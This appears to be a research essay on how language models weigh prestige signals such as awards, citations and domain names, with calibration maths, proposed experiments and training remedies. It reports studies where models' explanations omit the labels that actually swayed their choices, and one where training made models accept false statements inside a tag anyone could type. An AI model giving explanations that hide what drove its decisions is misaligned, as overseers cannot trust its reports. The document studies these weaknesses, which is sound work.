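The hoax then gained prestige when researchers cited one of the preprints in a peer-reviewed article that described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström thinks this made chatbots more likely to treat it as real. The journal has since retracted the article. Before the retraction, a model that relied only on peer-reviewed work could have repeated the claim and cited the article as support. Opening the original paper would have revealed the statement that it was made up.

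## How to test whether a model gives prestige the right weight

If adding a prestige signal to a source changes a model's answer, the signal influenced the model, but the influence was not necessarily too strong. A model that ignores prestige completely would score best in an experiment that only counts changed answers, even though some prizes deserve some weight. Researchers therefore also need a standard for how much the answer should change.

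### When a model should change its answer

In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) asked four models 5,000 multiple-choice questions in five languages. They asked each question plainly, then again with an added claim that someone had chosen a particular wrong option. Models that had first answered correctly switched to the wrong option 41.1% of the time when "a subject expert" had chosen it and 12.5% of the time when "most people" had.

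Ravikiran and Vohra point out that when a model switches to a source's answer, this does not prove that it is deferring irrationally. Suppose a question has ten options, and a model gives 60% to its first answer and 5% to option X. It then learns that a source that is right 90% of the time chose X. If X is correct, the source had a 90% chance of choosing it. If the model's first answer is correct, the source had about a 1.1% chance of choosing X, assuming its mistakes fall evenly on the nine wrong options. The likelihood ratio is 81, which raises the odds of X against the first answer from 1:12 to almost 7:1. The model should switch, even if X later turns out to be wrong. If the source is right only 20% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 2.25 and the model should keep its first answer.

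The researchers tested statements of this kind. The table shows how often each model switched from a correct answer to the wrong one.

| Model | Source "correct 20% of the time" | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Gemma distinguished good sources from poor ones, while GPT-5.4 barely did and Qwen did not, even though the last column makes GPT-5.4 look the most robust and Gemma the least. The researchers did not measure how confident the models were in their first answers, so we can't tell which model came closest to the right amount of trust.

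### What average calibration can hide

A model is calibrated if the claims it gives a 70% probability turn out to be correct 70% of the time, and likewise at other levels of confidence. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures how far the stated probabilities were from what turned out to be true:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a model gives each claim and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. A model that gives every claim a 50% probability scores 0.25.

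Suppose a model gives 70% to every claim in a set of 200, half of them from sources with a badge.

| Claims | Confidence | Correct | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from badged sources | 70% | 50 | 0.29 |
| 100 from unbadged sources | 70% | 90 | 0.13 |
| All 200 | 70% | 140 | 0.21 |

The model is perfectly calibrated overall, because 140 of 200 is 70%. Yet its confidence is 20 points too high for the badged claims and 20 points too low for the rest. If it had assigned 50% to the badged claims and 90% to the others, it would still have been calibrated overall, and its Brier score would have fallen from 0.21 to 0.17. The overall score of 0.21 does not reveal the problem, since any calibrated model that always assigned 70% would get the same score. Researchers therefore need to calculate calibration separately for claims with and without the badge.

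Calibration by group still doesn't show why a model is overconfident in badged claims. The model may have ignored the badge when it should have treated it as a bad sign. Or the badged claims may have looked weaker, and the badge may have raised the model's confidence in them from 50% to 70%. A label swap can distinguish these explanations, because removing the badge would change the answers only in the second case. But a label swap alone wouldn't reveal the error in the first case, so a full test needs both methods.

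### Measuring excess weight

A model's excess weight is the difference between how far a signal moved it and how far the signal should have moved it:

excess weight = log-odds after − log-odds before − log(likelihood ratio)

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so a 50% chance has log-odds of 0. They suit this purpose because a given likelihood ratio always changes them by the same amount. A ratio of 4 adds 1.39 to the log-odds whether the model starts at 50% or 95%. The same ratio raises the probability by 30 percentage points from 50%, but by fewer than four from 95%.

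The vanity award in the two-book example had a ratio of 0.83, which warrants a shift of −0.18. If the award moves a model from 50% to 70%, the actual shift is log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. The excess is 0.85 − (−0.18), or 1.03, so the model treated the award as if its ratio were 2.8 times as high as it was. The same move in response to the juried prize, which had a ratio of 4, would give an excess of 0.85 − 1.39, or −0.54, so the model would be giving the prize too little weight.

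The closest published test is by Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* They told two small models that a predictor with a stated accuracy favoured one of four answers. If the predictor is right with probability *r* and otherwise picks evenly among the wrong answers, the warranted shift towards the favoured answer is log(3*r*/(1 − *r*)). This is zero at 25%, the accuracy of a random guess, and negative below that.

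Raising the predictor's stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have increased the shift towards its answer by 5.89, but the increase was only 1.46 in Qwen 3.5 2B and 0.40 in Gemma 4 E2B. Both models moved towards the predictor's answer even when its stated accuracy was zero, which should have ruled that answer out. They did move away from an answer when a professor said it was wrong, so the problem was how they used the accuracy figure.

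On average, these models also shifted towards an answer favoured by the user's dog, by at least enough to turn a 50% chance into 88%. Simply mentioning an answer evidently has a large effect. An experiment on awards should therefore compare two sources that make the same claim, one that mentions the award and one with a neutral sentence in its place.

Guo and colleagues estimated probabilities by asking each question up to 500 times and counting the answers. These counts can differ from the model's beliefs, because a model that is 55% sure of an answer and always gives its best guess will choose that answer every time. A slight change in belief can then reverse all its answers. Price-equivalents avoid this problem for products but not for claims. Asking the model for a probability is more direct, but its stated probability may not match how it acts. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and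 Thorne, 2025) used stated confidence, the probabilities of the model's words and repeated sampling. Using at least two of these methods would show whether an apparent excess weight on prestige depends on how it is measured.

A small shift in response to prestige isn't necessarily a good sign, because the model may respond weakly to evidence in general. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) measured how far models moved towards the truth as they read up to 16 pieces of evidence. Qwen3 moved the most, enough to raise a 50% chance to 73%, while Claude Opus 5 moved the least, enough to raise it to 58%.

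### A proposed experiment

Nobody seems to have measured excess weight for awards. The following design is a proposal for doing so.

Researchers would collect 200 obscure facts, such as the years in which small-town hospitals opened, that archives can settle but models do not know. They would first ask the models each question without any sources and drop those that the models could answer. For each remaining fact, they would write two short book extracts, one with the correct year and one with a wrong year. They would then add one of these labels to one of the extracts, or leave both without a label:

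| Label | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | No added sentence | The starting point |
| Neutral sentence | "This book has a plain blue cover." | The effect of extra text |
| Juried prize | "This book won the Bancroft Prize." | A selective award |
| Vanity award | The name of a real award that most paying entrants win | A true but weak credential |
| Invented award | "This book won the Ostrander History Medal." | The effect of sounding like an award |
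| Bestseller claim | "This book was a number one bestseller." | Popularity |

The sentences would be about equally long. Each label would appear on the extract with the correct year in half of its trials and on the extract with the wrong year in the other half. The researchers should report the error rates for the two halves separately, because a combined rate could hide the label's effect, as it may have done in AuthorityBench.

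Half the prompts would also contain direct evidence, such as a newspaper report from the hospital's opening day. Each pair of extracts would appear in both orders. There are 11 ways to label a pair, counting the unlabelled version once, so 200 facts would produce 200 × 11 × 2 × 2, or 8,800, prompts. Running each prompt 25 times in separate conversations would give 220,000 answers, as many as Ravikiran and Vohra collected.

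The repeated runs are necessary because models sometimes change their answers even when the prompt stays the same. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked six models to pick the better of two answers, then repeated the comparison once unchanged and once with a fake citation added to one answer. ChatGPT changed its verdict in 9.4% of the unchanged repeats and 33.8% of those with the citation, so the citation clearly had an effect. GPT-4 Turbo changed its verdict in 14.4% and 15.4%, so nearly all of its changes could have been random. Without the unchanged repeats, a tester might have attributed the full 15.4% to the citation.

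The prompts with direct evidence test screening off. Varying the quality of that evidence, from a passing mention in a letter to the hospital's own records, would show whether the effect of the prize shrinks as the evidence improves. The best evidence may make the model almost certain, which makes log-odds hard to measure. The difference between 99% and 99.9% is 2.3 in log-odds, more than the warranted effect of the juried prize, but 25 runs are too few to detect it.

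Direct evidence also shows whether a model has avoided bias by refusing to judge. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) gave models pairs of answers that had the same content, but only one answer in each pair displayed citations. GPT-5.5 preferred the version with citations 85.8% of the time on one set of questions, although it could have declared a tie. Strict instructions to ignore citations removed this kind of preference. But under those instructions, when one answer had more complete reasoning, GPT-5.5 chose it only 2% of the time and called almost all the other pairs ties.

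A two-step procedure worked much better. A model first rewrote each answer as a plain record of its conclusion and supporting evidence, without the citations, and then compared the records. All three commercial models chose the better answer at least 97% of the time. Zhao and colleagues caution that the first step may already involve some judging, because the model notes any missing support.

### Estimating the ratio from fact-checked books

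The proposed experiment can measure how far a label moves a model. Because the researchers put each label on correct and wrong years equally often, the labels in the experiment are no evidence of which year is right. To work out how far a label should move the model, researchers have to estimate the likelihood ratio from real books.

Researchers could take 100 history books that won an award and 100 similar ones that did not, and draw 20 checkable claims at random from each. Fact-checkers who did not know which books had won would compare the claims with original records. If few books win the award, the ratio is approximately:

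likelihood ratio ≈ (correct ÷ wrong claims in winners) / (correct ÷ wrong claims in other books)

Suppose 1,920 of the 2,000 claims from winners are correct, compared with 1,880 of the 2,000 from other books. The ratio is (1,920/80) / (1,880/120), or 1.53, which would raise a 50% chance of being correct to about 60%. Even after 4,000 checks, the plausible range would be about 1.15 to 2.05. It would be wider if most of the errors came from a few careless authors.

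This ratio describes an average claim, but models mostly need help with claims on which books disagree. These are probably harder to get right, so the sample should include plenty of them. The type of mistake also matters. If many histories have copied the same wrong year from one another, another book with that year adds little support for it. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) allows for this in its formula for the ideal shift, which gives a source's answer more weight if the source would rarely give that answer by mistake.

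Researchers should also compare prizewinners with books that are similar in the other ways the model can see. If the prompt names the publisher, for example, they should compare winners with other books from the same publisher, because the prize may add little to what the publisher's name already indicates.

Researchers could also use the fact-checked books to measure calibration by group. They could show a model the real extracts with their real badges, ask how likely each claim is to be correct, and compare its answers with the fact-checkers' findings.

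### Recognising an award or investigating it

A model may give weight to a famous prize because of how the jury works, or just because the prize's name appeared often in its training data. Researchers could test which by changing the name and the described selection process separately.

Researchers could invent an award, the Ostrander History Medal, and write two versions of a page about it. In one, three named historians check references and choose two winners from 400 books. In the other, entry costs $99 and 300 of the 400 books win. A model that investigates the award should give it more weight in the first version. If the model's confidence is the same in both, it is responding to the name or to the presence of an award. The researchers could then give the lax process a name that resembles a famous prize and the strict process an unfamiliar one. A model that prefers the book with the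 familiar-sounding award is relying on name recognition.

A model with a search tool would have to find the organiser's page itself. The researchers should record whether it opens the page. More importantly, they should check whether its answer changes when the page's contents change, because it might read about the 300 winners and still treat the medal as a distinction.

Searching can also give false reassurance. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether models noticed that documents were out of date. The models caught fewer problems when an incomplete record included an accurate note that no replacement was listed. A model that searches for complaints about an award and finds none could make a similar mistake, particularly if the award is too obscure to have drawn any.

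### Why a model's explanation is not enough

It would be much easier to ask a model why it preferred a source, but the evidence on whether this works is mixed. In individual cases that Ye and colleagues examined in 2024, models openly said that they preferred answers with citations, even fake ones, which suggested that asking could work. A 2025 study found evidence against relying on models' explanations.

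*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. Each text had a label giving its supposed source. When the first answer to a factual question was labelled as coming from an expert and the second from an unknown source, GPT-4o chose the first 62% of the time. When the researchers swapped the labels, it chose the first 44% of the time. Both models explained their choices by citing qualities such as clarity and completeness, and never mentioned the labels.

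The prompt asked for a brief explanation of why the chosen text was better, which encourages comments on the text and not on its author. The lack of any mention of the author's prestige is therefore weak evidence that the models were concealing its influence. The study ran each comparison only once, and some of its smaller effects amount to three or four verdicts out of 100. Still, anyone who relied on the explanations would have missed an 18-point effect.

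*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with six models, also labelled authors by education, age, gender and ethnicity. Qwen3 235B mentioned the authors' education in 76% of its explanations for factual answers but only 13% for stories. Yet swapping the education labels on stories changed how often it chose the first story by 74 percentage points. It mentioned ethnicity in 46% of its explanations for factual answers, where those labels changed its choices by only 3 points. How often a model mentions a label is therefore a poor guide to how much the label influences its choices.

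Newer models sometimes mention these signals when explaining their choices. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, nearly all the explanations for choosing an answer with citations mentioned sources or citations. This may be because the citations were part of the answer, while Marioriyad and colleagues added their labels separately. Instructions can also change what a model says more than what it does, a say-do gap that Jinadu and colleagues measured. Explanations can suggest which signals to test, but finding out how much a signal affects a model's choices requires changing the signal.

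### Testing without an agreed ratio

A serious objection to the excess-weight measure is that nobody knows the likelihood ratio of most awards. Even where ratings of sources exist, people dispute them. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of how models judge news outlets, compares the models with the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check but treats those ratings as one professional standard rather than as the truth about any outlet. If the reference ratio is wrong, the excess weight will be wrong by the same amount in log-odds.

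Researchers can still report the ratio that would justify the model's change in confidence. Going from 50% to 70% multiplies the odds by 2.33, which is right only if the award is 2.33 times as common on correct claims as on wrong ones. Sometimes the number of winners is enough to rule that out. For finalists in the award that Mary Garden entered, the ratio could be at most 2 if half the entries contained an error, which would justify going from 50% to at most 67%. A model that went to 70% would be giving the award too much weight, however good the judges were. This limit depends on the assumed share of entries with errors, and it would be higher if careful authors were more likely to enter.

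Other tests need only a ranking of sources by reliability. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told them that a news outlet had given a certain figure. A sensible model should change its answer more when the outlet is more reliable, even if nobody knows exactly how much more. In nearly 670,000 trials, the size of the change correlated at only 0.03 with the outlet's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity.

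Ashkinaze and colleagues also asked the models to rate each outlet before reconsidering their answers. The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the reference ratings, so they were moderately accurate about which outlets were reliable. But the correlation between the models' own ratings and how far they changed their answers was only 0.46, so they made limited use of those ratings. Misjudging outlets and underusing the ratings need different remedies, and a single measure of excess weight would combine the two faults.

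Researchers can also test whether a model's probability estimates are consistent with each other. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) asked models how likely a claim was, how likely a piece of evidence would be if the claim were true, and how likely it would be if the claim were false. Bayes' theorem uses these estimates to calculate how likely the model should consider the claim after seeing the evidence. Suppose a model gives a book an even chance of being accurate, and estimates that 10% of accurate books and 12% of inaccurate ones would have a certain award. Learning that the book has the award should lower the model's estimate to 45%. If the model gives 70% instead, its estimates are inconsistent, whatever the real percentages are. In one set of their tests, which did not involve awards, the typical gap between the probability a model gave and the one implied by its other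 estimates was 20 percentage points for GPT-4o mini and 27 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

A model can weigh an award consistently and still give it the wrong weight, for example by treating the award as three times as common on accurate books as on inaccurate ones when it is not. If the true ratio is unknown, the model's own estimate cannot replace it. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) found that a model asked directly for the logarithm of a likelihood ratio gave inflated answers, often with the wrong sign. Asking the model to score the evidence separately under each outcome worked better.

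Researchers can also invent sources and state their track records, so they know from the start how much an award should change a model's judgment. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) uses fictional informants so models can't rely on real reputations. For an award, the prompt could say that 90% of a jury's past winners gave the right year, compared with 50% of all books. A model with no other information should then give a new winner's year a 90% chance of being correct. This tests whether a model can use a jury's record, but not whether it would look for one.

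The prompts with direct evidence in the proposed experiment also need no reference ratio. If the page includes the hospital's own records and the model can read them, a prize should add almost nothing, whether the prize's ratio without the records is 0.83 or 4. A model that still moves by 0.85 gives the prize too much weight in either case.

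## How training shapes trust in sources and could correct it

A developer who finds that a model gives a prize too much weight has to change how the model learns, and it helps to know where the weight came from. A model does most of its learning in pretraining, when it is trained to predict the next piece of text in billions of documents. This training can lead it to favour some sources over others, even though nobody tells it which are reliable. Suppose a records office's pages agree with what other documents say about the same people, and a gossip forum's posts do not. A model that learns what the records say will predict those other documents better.

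### Learning to trust from prediction alone

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, produced this effect in a small experiment. They replaced the names of famous people with random strings, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on definitions, which linked the strings to people, and on questions and answers about those people. Each definition began with one of two tags, also random strings. The "reliable" tag marked definitions that always matched the answers, so if xyz was defined as Cleopatra, the answers about xyz described a queen, while the "unreliable" tag marked definitions that never matched.

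The researchers next trained the model on definitions of new people, using both tags but no questions. Afterwards the model answered questions about them better if their definitions had the reliable tag. Nothing in this second stage rewarded the difference, so the model must have learned it in the first. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text. The effect was small but grew with model size.

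In one variation, each tag was right only half the time, and the model ignored the tags. In another, the reliable tag was right 95% of the time, and the model relied more on the tag than on whether a definition fitted the answers it had seen. A source that is nearly always right might therefore pass its few errors on to a model, even if other documents contradict them.

When the researchers asked directly who xyz was, the model did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable tag, which is hard to explain. It may have learned to discount the unreliable tag more than to favour the reliable one, but it did better with the reliable tag when the researchers merged the two stages.

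A false source can also help a model predict other text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a conspiracy theory could look reliable to a model because so many other documents agree with it. The same could happen with a prizewinning history. If reviews and encyclopaedia entries repeat the book's date for a battle, learning that date from the book will help a model predict them, even if the date is wrong.

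### Source labels in pretraining

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested how a source label affects what a model remembers. They trained models on invented biographies. One-eighth of the text was about people whose details appeared 100 times each. The rest was junk, drawn from biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared at most once. The junk cut the amount the model could remember about the first group by a factor of 20. When the researchers put a special marker at the start of every biography in that group, the reduction was only a factor of two.

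Allen-Zhu and Li compare the marker to Wikipedia's domain name and conclude that models can learn on their own which domains are rich in knowledge. But the researchers made up both the useful and the junk biographies, so neither set was truer than the other. The useful ones differed only in being repeated, so the marker predicted repetition, which is closer to fame than to accuracy.

Later work confirmed that source labels also help models learn from real web pages. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each page's domain name before its text for the first 90% of training and left it out for the rest. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way did as well on ten standard tests as one trained normally on 50% more text. After experiments with scrambled domain names, the researchers concluded that the label mainly groups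 documents by source.

Putting a domain name in front of a question also changed how well the finished model answered. On everyday-knowledge questions, it scored 60.9% with the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, and 53.6% with that of the message board 4chan. The address of a trivia site that Gao and colleagues had invented also helped. The model had never seen that site, so it was responding to what the name sounded like. A new medal with a distinguished name could have the same effect.

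Researchers disagree about which labels are useful. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that web addresses sped up training but quality scores and topic labels did not. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that scores and topics also help if they are fine-grained. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages to show that labels can make a model worse at identifying the kind of text from a short passage. These findings concern how fast models learn and how well they do on general tests, not whether seeing source labels leads a model to trust accurate sources more.

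*Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that training a model on documents could make it believe their claims even when the documents had clear signs of being false. The signs weakened the belief only when the claims were egregious. The models could easily tell that the documents were false when asked directly, but they did not use that ability while learning from them.

Training can also give a label far too much influence over what a model accepts. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers trained models to accept statements inside a particular tag. A measure of the models' internal activity that normally detects false statements dropped almost to zero when the statement was inside the tag. After two rebuttals, the trained models still held to the false fact in 47% to 55% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. A developer might want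 such a tag for trusted documents, but the models would also accept statements from anyone else who could type it.

### What human raters and rewards may add

After pretraining, developers usually show people pairs of answers and train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. If raters prefer an answer that cites Harvard to an equally good one that cites an unknown website, the model can get a better rating by citing Harvard. The students in Hovland and Weiss's experiment judged the same article to be better justified when it was attributed to a trusted source, so raters are probably influenced by trusted names too.

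Raters may have strengthened models' preference for prestigious sources, but this is still conjecture. Khan and colleagues suggest that models may rank sources alike because of shared web data, which points to pretraining. But they also found a difference between Meta's and DeepSeek's versions of Llama, which shows that later stages matter too. Neither point separates the raters' effect from the rest of training. A direct test would run the same label swap on one model before and after preference training, then repeat the training with the sources' names hidden from the raters.

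The evidence about automatic rewards is firmer. In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) gave models claims with evidence from sources labelled as high or low trust, then swapped the labels without changing the evidence. The swap changed 10.5% of Qwen3 8B's confident verdicts before further training and 15.0% after reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards good answers. The rewards covered the format, the verdict and the cited evidence, but not source trust.

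The whole increase in switched verdicts came from switches to or from "not enough information", while reversals between "supported" and "refuted" fell from 4.2% to 2.6%. This doesn't fit well with one possible cause of the increase, which is that every training claim with a low-trust source happened to be false, so a model could earn rewards by judging such claims false from the label alone. Training made little consistent difference to the smaller Qwen3 4B.

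### What developers tell raters and models

Google's guidelines for the people who rate its search results treat a prestigious award, such as a Pulitzer Prize, as strong evidence that a news site has a good reputation. The guidelines show what a careful rater may believe the job requires, but they are not evidence about how Google trains chatbots, because it uses these ratings to evaluate its search engine.

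In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to use judgment about what it reads. Claude may trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be sceptical of low-quality websites. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should not follow instructions in a web page by default, but it may still accept the page's claims as true.

These rules are sensible, but they don't specify how much an award should count. A model told to be sceptical of low-quality sites still has to recognise them, and if it has learned to judge quality by fame, it will treat little-known sites as low-quality.

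### Training a model not to count copies

Schuster and colleagues designed a remedy for one clear error, which is that models believe a claim more when the same source repeats it. They began with two copies of Gemma 3 4B. One, the teacher, stayed fixed. The other, the student, learned to give the same answer probabilities whether or not a table appeared twice. Training reduced this quantity:

loss = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

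D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose the teacher gives a registry's date a 60% chance of being right when a single post contradicts it. If the post appears twice, the student may start at 30%, and the second term pushes it back towards 60%. The first term keeps the student's probabilities from shifting in cases without repetition.

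The training data came from only 12 invented people, places and other entities, with newspapers and individuals as sources. The researchers tested the student on 361 other entities, with government agencies and social media users as sources, which did not appear in the training data. They also added an instruction to consider credibility, so the results show the combined effect of the training and the instruction.

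| Government source against | Effect of repetition, before | After | Preference for government, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A table with no source | 45.9 points | 9.55 | 29.6 points | 21.5 |
| A social media user | 33.2 points | 7.2 | 3.4 points | 9.1 |

The first row gives the study's headline figures, a 79.2% cut in repetition bias with 72.5% of the original preference kept.

The student keeps roughly the teacher's ranking of sources, including any mistakes in it, because this method doesn't teach it which sources are reliable. It may also learn to discount agreement too broadly. After training, the model treated identical tables from two users more like one table with two names on it, which is appropriate if one user copied the other but not if they looked up the date separately. The training data could include both cases, with clues in the text to distinguish them.

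### Supplying credibility labels

An older approach gives the model a credibility label for each document and trains it to use the labels. In *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) found that models made little use of such labels when they were only added to the prompt. The researchers therefore built about 15,000 training examples in which every document was labeled high, medium or low. They gave GPT-3.5 the correct answers, had it write explanations that referred to the labels, and trained smaller models to produce similar explanations.

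One of their tests used 480 news questions and mixed real articles with fake ones written by language models. Mistral 7B scored 0.315 out of 1 when it saw the labels without special training, while the trained version scored 0.613. The labels in this test were always right because the researchers knew which articles were fake, but a real system would have to get its labels some other way.

The training labels measured only how relevant a document was to the question. The tests also considered its age and the reliability of its source, and a document's final label was the lower of its source rating and its score for relevance and age. The model learned to follow credibility labels without learning what makes a source credible. If a developer labels every famous publisher "high", the labels become a new list of trusted names.

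Newer systems often have the same weakness. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) moves documents up or down the ranking by source type. It reports good results on 120 health documents, but assumes that the software can identify low-credibility documents by their type. *ReliableRAG* (2026) includes an ideal setting, where Wikipedia text gets 10 points and planted misinformation gets 1, to show how well a model could do with good scores. It also includes a more realistic setting, where another model has to work out the scores.

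### Estimating reliability by cross-checking

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, object that reputation is no help with obscure sources and may not match reliability anyway. Their system works out each source's reliability by comparing its answers with those of other sources:

1. Give every source the same weight and ask all of them a set of factual questions.
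2. For each question, take the answer with the largest total weight.
3. Calculate how often each source agreed with the chosen answers, leaving out questions it could not answer.
4. Give sources that agreed more often a larger weight, and repeat from step 2 until the weights settle.

A source's weight is the number of sources multiplied by its estimated reliability (its rate of agreement), minus 1. In one of the paper's examples, three of six sources had an answer to when a television series would return. Two sources with reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32 gave November 2018, and one with a reliability of 0.89 gave November 2017. The first two have a combined weight of 1.48 (0.56 + 0.92), and the third has a weight of 4.34. A simple majority would have chosen 2018, but the weighted vote correctly chose 2017.

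Hwang and colleagues also tried the method on two politicians and a social media account that shares breaking news, using Google News to check each claim. It estimated that 17.5% of one politician's claims were true, compared with 16.5% according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact. For the other politician, the estimate was 53.9% and PolitiFact's figure was 60.6%. For the account, the estimate was 66.0%, compared with 73.8% when the researchers checked its posts by hand. The politicians may have been easy cases, because fact-checkers had already examined their claims and the search could have found those verdicts.

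This remedy comes closest so far to measuring reliability, because it weights each source by its answers and ignores its name. But it measures agreement, whatever the cause. Ron Stoner's website agreed perfectly with the Wikipedia paragraph he had written himself. If enough sources copy the same error, the method will give them more weight and give less to the one source whose author checked. *CrEst* (2025) also estimates credibility from agreement between documents, so it seems to have the same problem.

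The estimates in Hwang's system stay outside the model, which has not learned to judge sources. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) describes a way to train models to do this when they answer questions in a group. The model first sees only the other models' past performance and summarizes how reliable each has been. It then sees the new question and their answers, so an attractive answer can't influence that assessment. The same order would suit prizes, since a model could read how well a jury's earlier winners had stood up to checking before it saw the book in question.

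### Rewarding search agents for good sources

In training, developers reward many search agents (models that look things up over several steps) for a correct final answer. An agent can earn this reward by guessing, or by finding the right answer on an unreliable page. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) therefore adds rewards for reasoning that is complete, grounded in cited sources and properly connected. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) describes a system whose "evidence quality" reward depends on whether the collected evidence leads to the correct answer. Neither method directly measures how accurate a source usually is.

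Two websites lend little support to a search agent's claim if both copied the same press release. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) proposes a series of judgments about an agent's whole search, including whether its sources are independent and whether it handles conflicting evidence properly, and trains models to give rewards based on those judgments. This approach rewards agents for how they check evidence and doesn't need a list of trusted names. However, it depends on a reward model that can tell independent reports from copies, which is often hard even for people.

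Su and colleagues trained models on each claim twice, once with the original trust labels and once with the high and low labels swapped, and rewarded the same correct verdict both times. With Qwen3 4B, this lowered the share of confident verdicts that changed after a swap from 8.9% to 7.8% in the main test and made a significant difference in four of six settings, but reversals did not become rarer. With the 8B model there was no detectable benefit. Explaining the rule in the prompt increased the changes in 14 of 15 comparisons, mostly because the models declined to decide more often.

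Su and colleagues want labels to affect a model's confidence and its decision to search further, but never its verdict. This rule makes sense when the model can judge the evidence directly, but not when two sources simply state different dates.

Better models may not solve the problem on their own. In experiments by Ashkinaze and colleagues, larger and newer models, up to GPT-5, were better at accepting claims that brought them closer to the truth, but no better at favouring reliable outlets. The researchers have released about 280,000 training questions, which others could use to test whether training helps.

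### A proposal: learn what each badge is worth

None of these methods teaches a model how much a particular prize says about accuracy. Training on fact-checked claims could. The model would read an extract from a book along with the book's badges, state the probability that a claim in it is correct, and receive a penalty equal to the squared error, as in the Brier score. This is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model does best on average by stating the true probability. If a share *q* of similar claims is correct and the model says *p*, the average penalty is:

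q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the first term on the right depends on the model's answer, and it is zero when *p* equals *q*. So the model learns the value of *q* among the training claims with a given badge, which depends on how those claims got their badges. For example, a training set might contain 10,000 claims, half of them correct, with the juried prize from the earlier example appearing on 2% of the correct claims and 0.5% of the wrong ones.

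| How claims get the badge | Correct claims with it | Wrong claims with it | What the model learns to say |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coin flip for every claim | 2,500 | 2,500 | 50% |
| At the real rates | 100 | 25 | 80% |
| An equal number of right and wrong claims | 100 | 100 | 50% |

Assigning badges by coin flip during training teaches the model to ignore them, because they are uninformative in that data. Krasheninnikov's model likewise learned to ignore tags that were right half the time. If developers assign every badge at random, the model will give a selective prize no more weight than one that most entrants win. Su's label swaps have a similar effect on the model's verdict, and if its confidence were also scored, they would teach it to ignore the labels when setting its confidence.

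Researchers often balance their data, so the mistake in the last row is easy to make. They can safely include extra prizewinning books to get more examples, as long as they sample right and wrong claims in their natural proportions.

Prize-winning sources may also have better prose or richer publishers, and a model might learn from those features instead of the prize badge. To separate them, researchers could remove the real badges and assign new ones at random to 2% of the correct claims and 0.5% of the wrong ones, matching the real rates.

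This would also break the link between the prize and the evidence that the jury saw. In the hospital example, a reader who had checked the documents learned nothing more from the sticker. If researchers assigned stickers by truth alone, a model that had seen the documents would learn to raise its confidence from 80% to 94% when it saw a sticker, counting the same evidence twice. To avoid this, they would need to follow the jury and give stickers to 10% of the books with sound documents, whether right or wrong, and to none of the others. If they don't know these rates, leaving the real badges on the real books is safer.

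To keep the model from memorising which awards are good, some of the training should use invented award names that change with each example, along with a description of how each award chose its winners. Only the description would then help the model predict whether a claim was correct. Researchers could test the model on real awards left out of training. They should also test which sources it cites, because a model may learn to state sensible probabilities and still cite a book because it won an award.

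The main obstacle is the amount of checking required. In the earlier example, checking 4,000 claims gave only a rough ratio for one award, and there are thousands of awards. Developers could begin with the kinds of award that appear most often in the text models process.

### When sellers adapt

The weight a model gives to a prize can be right when the model learns it and become wrong later. Suppose a model has learned to give a prizewinner's claims an 80% chance of being correct. Publishers then notice that the prize gets their books into AI answers, the organiser adds categories to meet the demand, and soon 2% of wrong claims carry the prize, the same share as for correct claims. The likelihood ratio has fallen from 4 to 1. If the model still assigns 80% when only half of the prizewinners' claims are correct, its average squared-error penalty is 0.34, compared with 0.25 for a model that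 ignores the prize.

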